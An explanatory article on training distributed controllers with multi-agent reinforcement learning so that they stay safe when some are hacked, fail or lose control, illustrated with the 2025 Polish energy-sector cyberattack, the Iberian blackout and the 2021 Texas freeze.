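# Learning safe policies for distributed controllers that may be hacked, break down or be hit by disasters

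## Distributed controllers, learned policies and the ways control is lost

In distributed control, several controllers, each running on separate hardware, control one system. A controller is a device or program that measures part of the system and chooses actions for it. Examples include the inverter that feeds a solar farm's power into the grid, the computer that runs a set of traffic lights and the on-board processor of one robot in a team. The rule a controller uses to choose its actions is its policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand or let the controllers learn one by trial and error, usually in simulation.

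*Learning robust policies when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) describes systems in which each controller executes its own policy on its own hardware. A hacker, an earthquake or a mechanical defect can make a controller deviate from its policy. Such events may be rare, but they can do great damage to a system that isn't prepared for them. Designers therefore need policies that work well in normal conditions and still hold up when a controller deviates.

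Safe policies matter most in systems where a small failure can spread. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) lists transport networks, communication networks, security systems and power grids as systems that the loss of a few nodes can destabilise, and calls such losses "significant rare events". Smart grids carry an added risk because attackers can get in through the communication channels that controllers need to coordinate energy use.

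### A task for two controllers

The test problem in the 2018 paper is small enough to introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Two controllers steer one robot across a ten-by-ten board. At each step, one can move the robot a square to the right, the other can move it a square down, and either can do nothing instead. If both move, the robot goes diagonally. It starts in the top left corner, and the run ends when it reaches the bottom right corner or steps into one of several puddles. The penalty is 1 point for each ordinary move and 1,000 for stepping into a puddle.

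The state is the square the robot stands on. Each controller picks an action, and the pair of actions is the joint action. The reward is the number that follows each move, here −1 or −1,000. An episode is a run from start to finish, and the return is its total reward. Nine safe moves give a return of −9, while four safe moves and then a puddle give −1,004. In long tasks, researchers often shrink later rewards using a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ.

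A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used learning methods, keeps a table with a Q-value for every pair of state and action. After each move it corrects one entry. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard update:

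Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the current state, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the table holds −10 for some move, the reward for the move is −1, and the highest entry for the next square is −5. With γ = 1, this experience gives an estimate of −1 − 5 = −6. With α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way there, from −10 to −9.6. For a single learner that sees the full state, the table converges to the correct values if the learner keeps trying all actions and α shrinks over time. Larger systems have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead.

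Now take a square with a puddle immediately to its right. Suppose that a short route to the corner begins with a diagonal move and takes six moves, while a long route begins straight down, keeps clear of the puddles and takes nine. With both controllers healthy, meaning that each executes its intended policy, the returns are −6 and −9, and Q-learning settles on the short route. But if the downward controller fails to act on the first move, the diagonal turns into a step to the right and the robot lands in the puddle, for a return of −1,000. On the long route the same failure leaves the robot where it was and wastes one move, for −10. If the failure has probability p, the expected returns are:

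- short route: −6(1 − p) − 1,000p
- long route: −9(1 − p) − 10p

The two routes have the same average result at p ≈ 0.003. At a failure probability of 0.001, the short route is better on average, at −6.99 against −9.00. At 0.01 it is much worse, at −15.94 against −9.01. Klima and colleagues found a similar shift in learned behaviour. Plain Q-learning produced a path of length 10 that ran close to the puddles. A modified rule that includes a probability κ (kappa) of losing control at each step produced paths of length 13 at κ = 0.01 and 16 at κ = 0.3.

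### From one controller to a team

Q-learning is based on the Markov decision process, a model consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each choice, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. The stochastic game extends this model to several controllers, which the literature calls agents. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) write it as (n, S, A₁…Aₙ, R₁…Rₙ, T) in *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*, where n is the number of controllers, S is the set of states, Aᵢ is the set of actions open to controller i, Rᵢ is the reward controller i receives for a given state and joint action, and T determines the next state. On the puddle board, n is 2, S contains 100 squares, A₁ is {stay, right} and A₂ is {stay, down}. Both controllers receive the same reward, which makes the task cooperative.

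In this game everyone can see the whole state. Real controllers seldom can: an inverter measures the voltage at its own connection and knows little about the far end of the line. The model for that situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it by nine items, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of controllers.
- S is the set of states, with a probability distribution over the state in which an episode starts.
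- Aᵢ is the set of actions of controller i.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the single reward that the whole team receives.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that controller i can make.
- O(a, s′, o) is the probability that the team makes the joint observation o after action a has led to s′.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
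- γ is the discount factor.

A single observation may not reveal which state the system is in, so a controller usually does better if it keeps a record of its past observations and actions. Its local policy maps that history to the next action, and the controllers' local policies together make up the joint policy.

The problem is much harder when each controller sees only part of the system. Over H steps, a controller with |Aᵢ| actions and |Oᵢ| possible observations has |Aᵢ| raised to the power (|Oᵢ|ᴴ − 1)/(|Oᵢ| − 1) deterministic policies. With two actions, two observations and five steps, that is 2³¹, about two billion. Two such controllers have 2⁶² joint policies, over four quintillion. Nobody searches such a space exhaustively, and practical methods find good policies without proving they are the best.

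The most common of these methods train all the controllers together, and the learning program can use information about every controller and the full state. In operation, each controller has only its own observations and relies on what training taught it to expect of teammates whose actions it may not see. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that these methods assume all controllers reliably carry out the actions their policies prescribe. When one malfunctions, the others keep acting on expectations that no longer hold.

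### Why ordinary training prepares a team poorly

The simplest reason is that most training contains no failures, because a simulated controller never breaks unless somebody programs it to. Even when failures do occur in the data, they are rare. If the downward controller on the puddle board fails once in a hundred moves, a learner can try the risky diagonal a hundred times and still have a 37% chance of never seeing it go wrong.

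Plain Q-learning also ignores the risk that a controller will take an action other than its best one. In Klima and colleagues' experiments, the controllers chose at random about one time in ten during training to discover good actions, and some of those choices sent the robot into a puddle. The update records that loss under the action taken, "move right", and leaves the entry for "move diagonally" unchanged. The maximum in the formula then values each square as though the team were certain to execute its best joint action there, so a route along the edge of a puddle looks as safe as any other.

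Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, show how the rarity of dangerous events makes it harder to train a neural network. Training adjusts the network along a gradient, the direction of change in its parameters that most improves the objective, and estimates this direction by averaging over samples. Suppose that only a fraction ρ (rho) of the samples, the dangerous ones, contributes to the true average, while the rest adds only noise of similar size. Then the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the learner counted only the dangerous samples. If ρ is one in a million, the noise is so large that it hides the signal. Counting only the dangerous samples would reduce the noise, but someone must first define which samples are dangerous. Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are not enough, because the learner also needs the near misses,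 in which the vehicle did something right.

Methods that aim directly at rare losses face the same shortage. Many of them optimise the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) note in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that the more extreme the cases, the fewer observations there are for estimating it. At the 99.9% level, a batch of 10,000 episodes provides only ten. Their paper and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to make better use of those few observations. This helps with rare events that appear in the data, but it seems unlikely to help much with an attack that has never happened.

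Testing a policy after training does not easily reveal rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a policy fails in less than a fraction ε (epsilon) of episodes. They trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, after which it fell in about one episode in 110,000. A tester who picks starting positions at random would need about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

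This matters because rare failures can do great harm. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car maker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. That company would learn almost nothing about whether to sell the car from its average performance over a few million accident-free miles.

Designers can work around the scarcity by simulating failures, as Mguni and colleagues do, or by including an assumed probability of failure in the learning rule, as Klima and colleagues did. Klima's rule lets controllers learn to choose cautious routes without experiencing an attack in training. Both methods require the designer to decide first what sort of failure to prepare for.

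### Questions that describe a failure

That choice matters because protection against one kind of failure often does not carry over to another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that teams that coped with disturbed actions could still fail when their observations were wrong. They also found that teams that coped with a small disturbance to every controller did not necessarily cope with a large disturbance to a single controller.

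Control is lost when a controller stops executing its policy, but a team can also fail when every controller does what it learned to do and their choices clash. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) study these failures in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They treat disagreement between the controllers' Q-values as a warning sign. If one controller predicts a return of 100 from a situation and its teammate, trained on the same reward, predicts 20, they have probably not learned to handle that situation together.

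*An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) distinguishes three ways a controller's actuator, the part that turns a command into a physical effect, can fail. In an outage, the actuator does nothing. A stuck actuator freezes at some value and ignores further commands. An actuator that has lost effectiveness delivers only a fraction of the commanded effort. A lost controller may also act at random, which is a common model of a malfunction, or it may be compromised, meaning that an attacker chooses its actions to do harm. On the puddle board, a downward controller with an outage never moves the robot down, while a compromised one waits until it can move the robot into a puddle.

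In a Byzantine failure, the broadest case, a component keeps operating but may behave in any way, including the most harmful. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". With three generals, a single traitor is enough to prevent a solution. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from the other lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. If a traitor can put anything into a message, agreement requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal, but the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors if nobody can forge a signed message.

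Controllers also take actions, however, as well as exchanging messages. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, stress that a compromised controller does its damage through the action it executes. Filtering out false messages cannot reverse an action that has already been taken, such as opening a valve.

It also matters how many controllers fail and whether they fail together. Klima and colleagues let an attacker take over one of their two controllers at a time. Lamport and colleagues' method for unsigned messages works with one traitor among four generals but fails with two. Real controllers often share a password, a supplier or a stretch of coastline, so one stolen password or one storm can disable many of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

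How long control is lost matters as much. In Klima and colleagues' model, control can pass to the attacker at one step and return at the next, so a careful route gives the team time to recover. Sun and Wang assume that the same unknown set of controllers stays compromised throughout. A lasting failure can make a task impossible. If the downward controller on the puddle board stops for good, no policy of the other controller can bring the robot to the bottom row.

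How healthy controllers can respond to a teammate's failure depends on whether they can detect it. In the 2015 work on actuator faults, each controller has a module that detects and locates that controller's own faults, possibly after a delay. In Sun and Wang's setting, by contrast, the team sees the planned action, the reward and the next state, but never learns which controllers are compromised or which action was actually executed.

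Finally, the failure may happen during training or in operation. Klima and colleagues separated the two by training their controllers for 200,000 episodes without attacks and then testing them over 50,000 episodes with attacks. Where controllers learn from one another's data, an attacker can corrupt the policy before it goes into service. According to *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026), early studies showed that a single hostile member can severely disrupt a whole team's learning.

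### Average, worst case and hard limits

After describing the failure, the designer still has to define what counts as a good policy under it. Three aims are common, and they can lead to different policies for the same failure.

Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected return, the average return with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the downward controller fails once in a thousand moves, this objective favours the short route past the puddle. But calculating the average requires a failure probability, and for a deliberate attack there may be no sound way to estimate one.

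A designer who distrusts such estimates can ask for a good worst case. Sun and Wang define the worst-case value of a policy π as

W(π) = inf E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H]

where Rₕ is the reward at step h and "inf" denotes the lowest expected return that any behaviour of the compromised controllers can produce. The policy is sure to reach this value in expectation whatever they do, as long as they stay within the assumed limits, such as which controllers an attacker can hold. On the board, if the downward controller may fail on the first move, the short route has a worst case of −1,000 and the long route −10. The long route wins, however unlikely the failure.

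The third aim is a limit that the system never crosses, such as a maximum voltage or a minimum distance between two vehicles. It differs from a good worst case because no amount of reward can justify crossing it. If the penalty for entering a puddle were only 8 points, the short route would have the better worst case, −8 against −10, but a rule against entering puddles would still exclude that route. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward subject to limits, but if a limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed it in some episodes. For example, an average of at most one puddle per thousand episodes permits one puddle in every thousand.

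Caution reduces performance under any of these aims. *Safe Start* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can typically avoid a catastrophe almost entirely by choosing conservatively enough, but that this is usually impractical, so most problems require balancing average performance against extreme risk. Mguni and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training, where a team that faces an adversary at every step learns to be so careful that its performance suffers. They therefore penalize their simulated adversary for each malfunction or give it a fixed budget, so that it strikes only where a failure would do the most damage. Whether that is the right compromise depends on the attacker, since a real one may have no such budget.

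A policy's robustness is how much performance it keeps during a disturbance, and its resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Li and colleagues illustrate both with a city's power grid. On an ordinary day, sensor noise and shifting demand disturb the grid slightly, and a robust grid runs almost unchanged. If an earthquake blacks out whole districts, robustness is the share of service that survives, and resilience is the grid's ability to stabilise and resume supply.

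Li and colleagues describe team policies that recover well from unusual starting points but fail under steady noise, because small errors repeatedly lead to the wrong action. Other policies perform reliably under continuous disturbance but cannot recover from an abnormal state, often because their training included few such states.

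## The December 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating electricity, but their grid operators could no longer monitor or command them. The main public account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, published in January 2026. It also describes attacks the same day on a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska concluded that one attacker carried out all the attacks and compared them to arson, because their only purpose was destruction.

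At the large heat and power plant, security software stopped the attackers' file-destroying program after it had started on more than 100 machines, and the plant kept supplying heat. Nothing stopped the attack on the controllers at the wind and solar farms.

### What the damaged controllers do

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation at its connection point, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts. Most of these substations have no staff. The distribution system operator, the company that runs the regional grid, supervises them remotely through a controller called a remote terminal unit, which reports the substation's condition and carries out the operator's commands. Separate controllers called protection relays detect faults and cut off the faulty section. Simpler devices connect the substation's older serial wiring to the network that leads to the operator.

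The attackers corrupted or deleted the software of the remote terminal units, so the units could no longer run. They also reset the connecting devices and gave them new passwords and unreachable network addresses, apparently to slow repairs. In two cases they also disabled protection relays. CERT Polska found signs that the attackers had automated at least part of this work.

SecurityWeek explains in *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* that most industrial devices that lose communication keep running in their last known state. This is why the power stayed on. That default is reasonable for a few hours, but it becomes riskier the longer it lasts because wind, sunshine and demand change while the settings stay the same.

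The operator of Poland's national high-voltage grid found that the attack did not affect the stability of the power system. CERT Polska reported that even losing all 30 farms would not have affected stability during that period. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* gives a second-hand estimate of 1.2 gigawatts for the affected capacity, about 5% of the country's output.

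One Polish minister said the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout, while the prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system had never been at risk. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure for the number of customers who get heat from the large plant, so the UK government may have confused heat with electricity. CERT Polska's analysis is closer to Tusk's account, at least for the wind and solar farms.

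### One password, many sites

Every affected farm had a device that served as both a firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance. Its login was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Many of the controllers behind it still had their default passwords.

CERT Polska notes that companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many sites. It could not confirm that the attackers spread this way, because the attackers had erased much of the evidence. But shared passwords did matter, since the attackers tried and failed to get into some computers that display a substation's status and had a different administrator password from the usual one. Those computers were left undamaged.

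A shared password makes a common-cause failure possible, and a short calculation shows how much this changes the odds. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for Poland. Suppose that each of 30 sites fails in a given year with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, then

P(all 30 fail) = 0.01³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰

which for practical purposes means never. Now suppose instead that the sites share one password, which leaks with probability 0.001. Whoever obtains it can disable every site, so

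P(all 30 can fail) = 0.001

This is 10⁵⁷ times the first figure, even though the password is ten times less likely to leak than a single site was to fail. Increasing the number of sites to 60 lowers the first probability to 10⁻¹²⁰ if they fail independently, but leaves the second at 0.001.

The average number of failures does not show this. Independent failures disable an average of 0.3 sites a year (30 × 0.01). Leaks of the shared password disable only 0.03 (30 × 0.001), assuming every leak leads to an attack on all the sites. A company that looked only at the average would therefore prefer the risk from the shared password.

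Separate passwords limit the damage from a leak but make small incidents more frequent. If the company divides the 30 sites into five groups of six, each with its own password that leaks independently with probability 0.001, the chance of losing all 30 sites drops to 10⁻¹⁵. The chance of losing at least one group rises to about 0.005, and the average loss stays at 0.03 sites. A factory-default password has a probability of leaking close to 1, because anyone with the manual may know it, so only the barriers in front of the device protect the device.

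The same arithmetic matters for training a team of controllers. A simulator that switches off each of 30 controllers independently, with probability 0.01 per episode, will disable five or more together in only about one episode in 86,000. A policy trained in this simulator will almost never encounter the kind of failure that happened in Poland unless the designer deliberately adds joint failures.

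### The second heat and power plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on another, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. At around 7 a.m. on 29 December, its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water shut down, and the plant stopped producing heat and electricity together. The attackers had stopped several of its controllers and locked them with a password.

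The plant's staff reset those controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. They started at about 7:30, but the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

The attackers had reached this plant through one of the wind farms. Grid operators use private mobile networks to communicate with remote sites, and any device on this network could contact any other. The attackers used the wind farm's equipment to find a controller at the plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. It found in surveys that the same weakness was common in Poland, and it believes that similar networks are widespread in other countries.

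Here the failures formed a chain, with one compromised site giving access to the next. Again with illustrative numbers, suppose attackers have a 0.001 probability of breaking into the plant directly each year, but succeed half the time once they control any of 30 wind farms on the same network. If they take over each farm independently with probability 0.01, the chance that they control at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The plant's own risk is then about 13%, more than a hundred times the risk of a direct break-in. Its managers could not have discovered this by examining the plant alone.

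### What the attackers did and what they could have done

Many controllers at the wind and solar farms failed on the same day. Phil Tonkin of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company that helped with the response, told SecurityWeek that nobody could restore some of the devices in the field. The operators could no longer monitor or command the farms, although local operation continued. Among types of actuator fault, this was closest to an outage.

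If performance means electricity produced, the farms were fully robust, because output did not fall. Their control systems were much less resilient, since recovery required repairing or replacing hardware. The second heat and power plant was less robust, because production stopped, but more resilient, because good backups and quick staff soon restored it. A single score for "coping with the attack" would not show this difference.

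CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, though they did not do so. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* argues that the attackers could have affected operations if they had known the individual sites better or had access to more of them at once. It is unclear whether they tried to send harmful commands. Dragos thinks the attackers rushed the operation and broke whatever they could reach, though it cannot explain why they hurried.

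At the second plant, the attackers explored the network for about a week and then interfered with the physical process, so their restraint at the farms was probably not due to a lack of ability. With similar preparation at the farms, they might have disconnected many of them at a moment of high demand or changed the control settings of solar inverters.

If a designer bases a policy on the damage at the farms, the team learns to cope with controllers that fall silent, but not with hostile ones that stay in service and may send false measurements. The observed damage is a lower bound on what attackers with this sort of access can do. CERT Polska's finding about stability gives some indication of the most harm they could do through these farms, but it covers only the loss of the farms' output under the conditions of those days. It doesn't cover an attack on 300 farms, or farms that inject power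 in a harmful way.

### The dispute over who was responsible

ESET, whose security software blocked the file-destroying program, attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group commonly linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Sandworm caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The program resembled one that ESET had already traced to Sandworm, and the attackers distributed it in a way the group often uses. ESET noted, as evidence against this attribution, that Sandworm had usually hidden its operations in Poland. Dragos also blamed, with moderate confidence, a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

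CERT Polska instead linked the attack to Static Tundra, a group with ties to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It found that the hacked servers and routers the attackers had worked through largely matched that group's infrastructure. It also saw some similarity between the file-destroying program and Sandworm's earlier tools, but considered it too weak to identify the program's author.

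In July 2026 the UK and the EU sided with CERT Polska and blamed the FSB's Centre 16. In *Cyber / Russia*, the EU accuses the centre of sabotage against Polish heat and power plants. Neither the UK statement nor the EU statement sets out its evidence, though both may draw on secret intelligence. In June, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had called European allegations of Russian sabotage and cyberattacks baseless, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

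The two technical accounts may be compatible. ESET attributed only the destructive program and allowed that another group could have broken in first. CERT Polska could not rule out that Sandworm took part. For the break-in, the case for the FSB looks stronger, since CERT Polska could study the attackers' route and ESET could not see how they first got in.

Any forecast also depends on who the attacker is. Sandworm had already caused two blackouts in Ukraine that a forecaster could learn from, but Static Tundra had no publicly known destructive attacks.

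### Why past attacks are a weak guide

The attack was the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Dragos, which had previously dealt only with incidents at single sites or opportunistic break-ins, calls it the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy sites. Estimating the probability of such an attack on 28 December by counting earlier cases would therefore have given zero.

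A record of no attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low, even under ideal conditions. If the probability of an attack were a constant 26% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years. Ten years without an attack therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk of roughly one in four at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 3% would take about a century without an attack, and remote-controlled solar farms have existed for much less time than that.

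Counting break-ins after an attack can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 farms have operated for ten years and had 30 break-ins, all on one day. That is 30 failures in 10,000 site-years, or 0.003 per site per year. If an analyst enters this rate into a model with independent failures, the probability of 30 or more break-ins in the same year is less than one in 10¹⁹, even though the rate comes from data that include such a year. For estimating the risk of a coordinated attack, the 30 break-ins count as one event.

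The records are also incomplete. At the second heat and power plant, contractors were doing maintenance on the day of the attack, and the company at first assumed that the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. If the plant had been the only target, its stoppage might well have been recorded as human error.

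Better records would eventually solve much of the problem for storms and worn-out parts, but attackers choose their targets, study the defences and change their methods when one stops working. Attacks can also become easier. The UK AI Security Institute found that two new OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no human or AI defenders responding, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An older model had failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

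Past incidents are not enough to set the failure probability in a learning rule, such as Klima and colleagues' κ, so it is safer for a designer to try a range of values and see where the policy changes. It is easier to find out how many controllers could fail together. A company can check which of its sites share a password, a supplier or a mobile network without predicting when anyone will attack. It can then train its controllers for the loss of each such group.

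## Failures without an attacker: Spain and Portugal in 2025, Texas in 2021

Cold weather or badly coordinated equipment can bring down a grid without an attacker. The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the Texas freeze of 2021 both involved cascading failure, in which the failure of one component makes others more likely to fail. In Spain, many of the devices that spread the failure were working as their owners had set them. In Texas, the cold disabled power plants and the gas supply and drove demand to a record.

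### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, convened 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to find the causes. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind, because the problem was too much voltage.

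Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A high-voltage line supplies reactive power whenever it is live, but it also absorbs more as it carries more current, so a lightly loaded line raises the voltage.

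In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, as their common protocol prescribed. This worked, but it also lightened the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, though not beyond its limits. ENTSO-E and Power Magazine give the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
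|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First swing, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second, slower swing, across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly as large renewable plants in Spain reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
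| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

### Why nothing held the voltage down

Under Spanish rules at the time, renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output, whatever the voltage. When these plants reduced their output, they also absorbed less reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that a reduction of 500 MW removed about 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) of absorption, because reactive power is 0.203 times output at a power factor of 0.98. The plants' inverters could have regulated the voltage by absorbing more as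 it rose, but the rules did not require this. Spain's system operator had noticed this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

Conventional power stations did have to help control the voltage, but the panel found that several large ones reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. They faced no financial penalty for this, and the rules did not specify how they should respond to fast changes.

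Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them during the swings, when the voltage was low. To reconnect them, operators had to make a decision and then switch them manually. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

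Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in speed, but in the panel's simulations Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

### Protection that spread the failure

Power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets high enough to damage equipment, which is sensible for a single plant. But when the Granada transformer disconnected, the plants behind it had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and losing that absorption raised the voltage elsewhere on the grid. The higher voltage triggered other relays, and each plant that disconnected to protect itself increased the risk to those still connected.

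An example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the settings. Suppose three plants disconnect at 435, 436 and 437 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. If the voltage drifts from 434 to 435 kV, the first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 436.5 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises it to 438 kV, and the third disconnects too. With settings of 435, 437 and 439 kV, the same drift would disconnect only the first plant.

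Spain had little such margin. Its rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the limit in the rest of Europe is 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel found that some relays were set to trip at even lower voltages than the rules allowed. Some also tripped without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass.

Operators could not easily detect the danger by watching the main grid. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kV grid there stood at 417.9 kV, inside the normal European range. But the relay responded to the voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side, which connects to the plants, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Many rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and neither the national operator nor the regional ones could monitor or control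 most of them.

As a last defence, the grid automatically cut off customers when the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. This worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Cutting demand also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so it was a poor remedy for this failure.

In reinforcement learning terms, each relay follows a policy that protects its own plant and does not account for the return of the whole system. Repairing or securing individual relays would not change that. To train a policy that avoids such a cascade, a designer has to simulate the relays with their real settings and delays, and reward the plants for their joint result. The policy must also act automatically, because the disconnections at Badajoz came 19 seconds after Granada and the next group followed about a second later.

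Albustami and Taha's method looks for such cascades in advance without learning. For each possible next event, their program calculates the voltage at every relay up to the time the relay would act, predicts which plants would disconnect and searches for the cheapest fast change in reactive power that would prevent this. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' response time. The method requires the relay settings or at least their limits. It marks a plant as uncertain when the data are too poor to show that the plant is safe, which seems wise given how many Spanish settings differed from the rules.

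### The Texas freeze of February 2021

Between 8 and 20 February 2021, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central United States broke down, ran below capacity or failed to start, for a total of 4,124 such failures. These figures come from FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. Gas-fired units made up 58% of the total and wind farms 27%. The inquiry divided the failures by cause:

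- Frozen equipment caused 44.2%.
- Fuel problems caused 31.4%, and most of these were shortages of natural gas, which alone caused 27.3% of all failures.
- Mechanical and electrical faults caused about 21%, and these also became more common as the temperature fell.

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lacked an average of 34,000 MW of generation for more than two days. That is nearly half its record winter demand of 69,871 MW, set on the evening of 14 February.

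The grid came closest to collapse a few hours later. American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz) when generation matches demand, and the frequency drops when demand is higher. ERCOT began ordering power cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, but generating units kept failing, and five failures between 1:44 and 1:49 removed 1,712 MW. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on relays that protect generators from running too slowly. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running, would have disconnected, and the whole ERCOT grid might have lost power.

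The frequency fell to a low of 59.304 Hz. ERCOT ordered a series of cuts that totaled 10,500 MW by 2:00, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after four minutes and 23 seconds, with less than five minutes left on the timer. As in Spain, the relays would have disconnected individual plants to protect them when the grid most needed their output, but in Texas the delay gave the operators enough time to act.

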